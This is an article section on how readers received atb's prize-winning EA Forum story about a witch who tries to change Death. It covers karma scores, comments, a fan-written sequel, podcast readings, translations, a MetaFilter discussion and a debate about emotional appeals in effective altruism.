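The commenter who had objected about the afterlife raised this problem too, asking why no mage among the untold billions of dead had ever made Death feel shame or guilt before. If the witch is the first in 100 billion, it would take a trillion people at that rate to produce ten like her. The story only partly answers the commenter's question. Earlier opponents tried force, disguise and a love spell, and Death had only ever watched human lives from outside, which explains why the witch's method works when theirs failed, but not why nobody had thought of it. Magic is old in this world, since Death last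 heard the words that end her spell in a city humans have long forgotten.

Her best hope is that the first change was the hardest. In the hospital, Death stays longer than the bargain requires for an ordinary man who is waiting for his son, even though nobody there casts a spell. If people like him can now affect Death, the plan doesn't depend on finding more witches.

Another reader connected the story with Scheffler's view of humanity as a project that runs across generations, to which each person contributes a tiny piece. They thought the story would work well as an argument for preventing human extinction on those grounds, without appealing to maximising total happiness. In Central Florida Public Media's *A Philosopher's Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler gives the example of a cancer researcher who learns that life on Earth will end shortly after their own death. The research would probably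 seem pointless, because we take it for granted that others will carry on after us. The witch's plan depends on later people in the same way, although nothing in the story threatens humanity with extinction. Scheffler's views support hers only in part, since Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin count him among those who agree with Williams about immortality.

Scheffler says that many people want to be part of something larger than themselves, and that the value of much of what they do depends on humanity's survival. In a review of his later book on future generations, the philosopher Hilary Greaves questions how much this view adds to ordinary moral concern. She says it would be "somewhat grotesque" to care about future people mainly because they make our own lives feel worthwhile. Scheffler rejects that reading and says that future people matter to us in their own right. The witch seems to have both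 motives. She takes pride in belonging to something bigger, but in the bargain she asks for three hours for somebody else.

The story also reminded the reader who brought up Scheffler of Anton Chigurh, the killer in *No Country for Old Men*, who asks a man he is about to shoot what use his rule was if it brought him to this. The witch has been compassionate and given up meat, and she dies at forty anyway. The reader believed that such rules are useful but found the question haunting. The question would be a stronger objection if the witch had followed her rules in order to stay alive.

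## How readers received the story

The EA Forum gives every post a karma score based on readers' weighted votes. In January 2026 atb's story had 378 karma and 47 comments. The next-highest entry on Gertler's index page for the contest, "The Reset Button", had 109 karma. Gertler's page already showed 356 karma and 46 comments for atb's story in April 2024, so it gained only 22 points over the next 21 months.

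Hardly anyone could have voted without knowing the judges' choice, so these figures don't independently confirm it. The EA Forum's *Effective altruism art and fiction* page dates the story to 10:24 UTC on 26 December 2021 and the results to 19 minutes later. Gertler had said that privately entered stories would carry their original submission dates, but this one evidently carries the date it went public. The announcement put atb's story first and quoted its opening, which it did for no other winner.

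A prize doesn't guarantee votes, though. Below first place, forum readers and judges ranked the entries quite differently. The three second-prize entries had 55, 46 and 39 karma in January 2026, while "Remove An Omnivore's Statue?" had 81 and "All the People You Could Come to Love" had 71 without winning anything. "The Reset Button", which received only an honourable mention, had more karma than any of these five. Readers probably liked atb's story for its own sake, but nobody can tell how it would have done as an ordinary entry in October.

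Karma is also a poor measure of influence. The forum's copy of "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", one of the contest's two models, has 39 points on the art and fiction page, while the other model, "500 Million, But Not A Single One More", has 601. Yet Gertler thought the fable had helped the movement grow. People had been reading it elsewhere since 2005 and had little reason to vote for a copy.

### What readers wrote

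About a third of the 47 comments are atb's own replies. Most of the others are short notes of thanks. At least four readers wrote that the story had made them cry. One of them had said the day before that they seemed to have lost the ability to cry. Another reader said that everyone they had sent the story to had cried but loved it.

One reader's father had died earlier that year, just as they came into the room to check on him. They found it touching to imagine that "an already-softened death was sitting there, reading, still waiting for me". This reader had been in Nathan's position and used the story's ending to think about their father's death. They also assumed that the witch's plan kept working after the hospital scene, which atb leaves open.

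Several people picked out the passage about compassion, and one had shared with friends its idea that compassion is a skill and not a gut reaction. Another quoted the witch's refusal to close her eyes to horror. Even the commenter who objected most to the story's reasoning needed to get up and walk around after the first memory. This commenter loved the idea of a debate with Death while a mage tries to imprison it, but thought the philosophy needed much more development.

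Some readers found the story late, two of them through Wrapped, the forum's yearly summary for its users. One of the two said that showing them the story was the best thing Wrapped had done. A third reader found it through someone else's comment.

Comments like these show how strongly the story affected some people, but they are a poor sample of everyone who opened it, because readers who gave up after the first memory had little reason to comment. Most of the commenters seem to have already been part of the effective altruism movement. One described their involvement as fairly unsentimental and found it "so nourishing to be part of this project". None of them said that the story had introduced them to the movement.

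### A sequel with engineers

The most elaborate response was a short continuation a reader posted as a comment. It takes place more than a decade after the last lone witch or wizard tried to snare Death in a dying spell. Such spells worked only at the moment of the caster's death, which made them hard to plan ethically. A team of engineers has replaced them with a device of electronics and crystals that fits under a hospital bed and contains a few cells from the dying patient. The engineers have tested hundreds of strategies in simulation, and they hope a machine can be faster than Death, which is faster than any human.

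The trap fails. Death feels a brief, disorienting pulse of magic, shakes his head at how crude it is, and takes the patient. Half an hour later a man pulls the box from under the bed and finds it mostly melted. One insulated corner still holds a memory chip with several gigabytes of scans, and the sensors have done much better than last time.

atb replied that the style was very different from their own but that the piece shared "something of the same spirit". Both the witch and the engineers expect to lose their own encounter and try to leave something behind for the next one. The engineers can also pass on what they learn, which the witch couldn't. But they have given up on persuading Death, and a long series of ambushes could easily make Death harsher. The commenter doesn't say whether her bargain had changed anything in the meantime.

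### Recordings and translations

Within days of the results, people were discussing how to get the winning entries to a wider audience. In the comments on Gertler's announcement, a guest manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that build the movement, argued that good human readings could be worth far more than they cost. The manager cited the success of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and guessed that its podcast version had helped, but admitted to not having checked. Speaking in a personal capacity, they promised up to $1,500 for recordings of the stories or of some recent conversations about AI, provided the readings were clearly better than a machine's.

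David Reinstein had already read atb's story aloud for a volunteer podcast that he and Garrett Baker had started in July 2021. In the episode notes, he apologized for his "half-assed accent work" (Baker, 2021, *Effective Altruism Forum Podcast*). He later uploaded a louder version with a stretch of silence removed. He also recorded "Do Good Better", one of the second-prize stories. These were among the podcast's last readings of full posts for some time. As of the 2022 announcement of a new podcast, the volunteers' most recent one had come out in January 2022 (EA Forum Team, 2022, *Announcing: EA Forum Podcast*).

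The Nonlinear Library, a project that turns forum posts into audio with a synthetic voice, produced its own version. One listener tried both this and Reinstein's reading, and preferred the synthetic version "by a significant margin". They mentioned this in case anyone had avoided the Nonlinear Library's readings because they still believed synthetic voices were bad. This preference goes against the fund manager's guess about fiction, but it is one person's opinion, and Reinstein's first upload had sound problems. atb thanked Reinstein for his reading before listening to it. When someone suggested that hearing it might help atb's writing, atb agreed and said they already read their work aloud when editing.

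Two readers asked about translating the story, one into Spanish for the Spanish-speaking effective altruism community and the other into Italian. The second expected it to be extremely hard to translate because it was so well written. atb gave permission for non-commercial translations and offered to link to them from the story. The first reader promised to post a link if the attempt went well. Neither the comments nor the story links to a translation, so the two readers may never have finished one.

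Another commenter on the results suggested making a video of the winning story, because the dragon fable had gained a lot from one. The art and fiction page lists animated versions of both works that served as the contest's models. Nobody has linked to a film of atb's story in its comments.

### Outside the forum

The clearest evidence of readers outside the movement is a discussion on MetaFilter, a general-interest site for sharing and discussing links. *I want my life to flash before your eyes* (brainwane, 2022), posted there on 8 July 2022, recommended atb's story as "much more about character than calculations". It also linked to "A Common Sense Guide to Doing the Most Good", an unfinished story about Superman as an effective altruist. That story had also been nominated in the contest, although its author, Alexander Wales, was one of the judges.

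brainwane wasn't a supporter of the movement. Most of what they heard about it struck them as "kind of ugly and inhumane", or came with proposals for extreme steps on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking). They shared the two stories because both were enjoyable and dealt with the movement's ideas in ways closer to their own values.

Of about twenty comments, three responded to atb's story. One member enjoyed it and was moved, another liked it quite a bit, and a third said they had just learned what a hedgehog slice is. The Superman story got more discussion, mainly about whether a perfectly effective altruist would end up taking away everyone else's free will. Most of the thread was an argument about effective altruism. The comment with the most favourites called effective altruism and the related rationalist movement an underexamined route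 to far-right politics, and didn't mention either story. Others attacked billionaires who give to charity. A member called kaibutsu defended part of the movement, praising GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, and careful trials of what charities achieve. But kaibutsu dismissed anyone in the movement who worried too much about distant future problems as mostly a "bullshit artist", arguing that nobody can estimate the odds.

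No AI appears in atb's story, and atb doesn't mention AI in their comments on it. The story's only connection to AI is that AI risk was one of the contest's suggested subjects.

### Did the story serve the contest's aim?

atb's story contains several of the ideas that the contest was meant to interest newcomers in, including concern for animals and for strangers. But it never names the movement, so a reader who finds it elsewhere has no obvious next step. The MetaFilter thread shows the difficulty with supplying one. Once brainwane had mentioned effective altruism, most people discussed that instead of the witch.

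Three days before that thread, a forum member named Michel had argued that the movement needed more writing of this kind. In *Emphasizing emotional altruism in effective altruism*, which links to the contest results, Michel (2022) claimed that strong feelings bring many people to the movement but that its members seldom talk about them. Michel's examples include awe at how much is at stake, outrage at preventable deaths, and a sense that people stand a chance only if they work together. Michel and others Michel had talked to had needed something like "500 Million, But Not A Single One More" before the ideas took hold. Michel asked for more personal essays, poetry and fiction, which didn't have to mention effective altruism explicitly.

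Michel expected this to make the movement more likeable, keep its members motivated and draw people in faster. Emotion would motivate people, and careful reasoning would direct their efforts. The evidence was mostly anecdotal and came from people who had joined, so it probably missed those who had read the same essays and felt nothing or felt manipulated.

Most of the replies were enthusiastic, but one critic complained that both the post and the comments were one-sided, citing Paul Bloom's book on the harms of empathy and the damage moral outrage can do. Another commenter worried that people would drift towards causes that feel good to think about, such as a wonderful future, and away from distressing ones, such as suffering. Michel accepted this and suggested choosing a problem by reasoning first, then looking for something in it to care about. A commenter who had taught a university seminar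 on emotions about ten times supported the call for more stories and films. But he thought few people could both write a great screenplay and understand the movement's ideas, and he didn't want artists to water those ideas down.

atb's story has something for both sides. It made people cry, and several of them valued it for saying that feeling another person's pain can get in the way of helping. On the farm the witch does roughly what Michel recommends, since the boys' laughter upsets her and she then works out what her reaction commits her to. But the worry about drifting towards appealing causes still applies. A reader could finish the story full of goodwill and spend it on whatever came to hand, because comparing ways of helping is a large part of effective altruism and the witch never does it. She lets Death pick who gets the three hours.

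Reach was a problem for all the winning entries. In the 2023 comments on *Announcing the AI Fables Writing Contest*, one of the top three winners worried about this and argued that the real impact would come from the one story that spread far beyond the movement. Such a story seemed hard to write on purpose, so he was putting most of his effort into a video channel that often animates essays the movement already likes. Another commenter estimated that a tweet about a video would bring it at least a few hundred viewers, while a tweet about a short story would probably bring fewer than ten readers.

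By that standard, atb's story hasn't succeeded, as far as anyone has recorded. It did better at something the organisers had asked for less directly, giving people already in the movement fiction they cared about and shared. Interest in such work has lasted. In April 2026, Gertler (2026) began collecting books, films and other works related to the movement's ideas that people would read or watch for fun, in *"Art with EA Vibes" database*.
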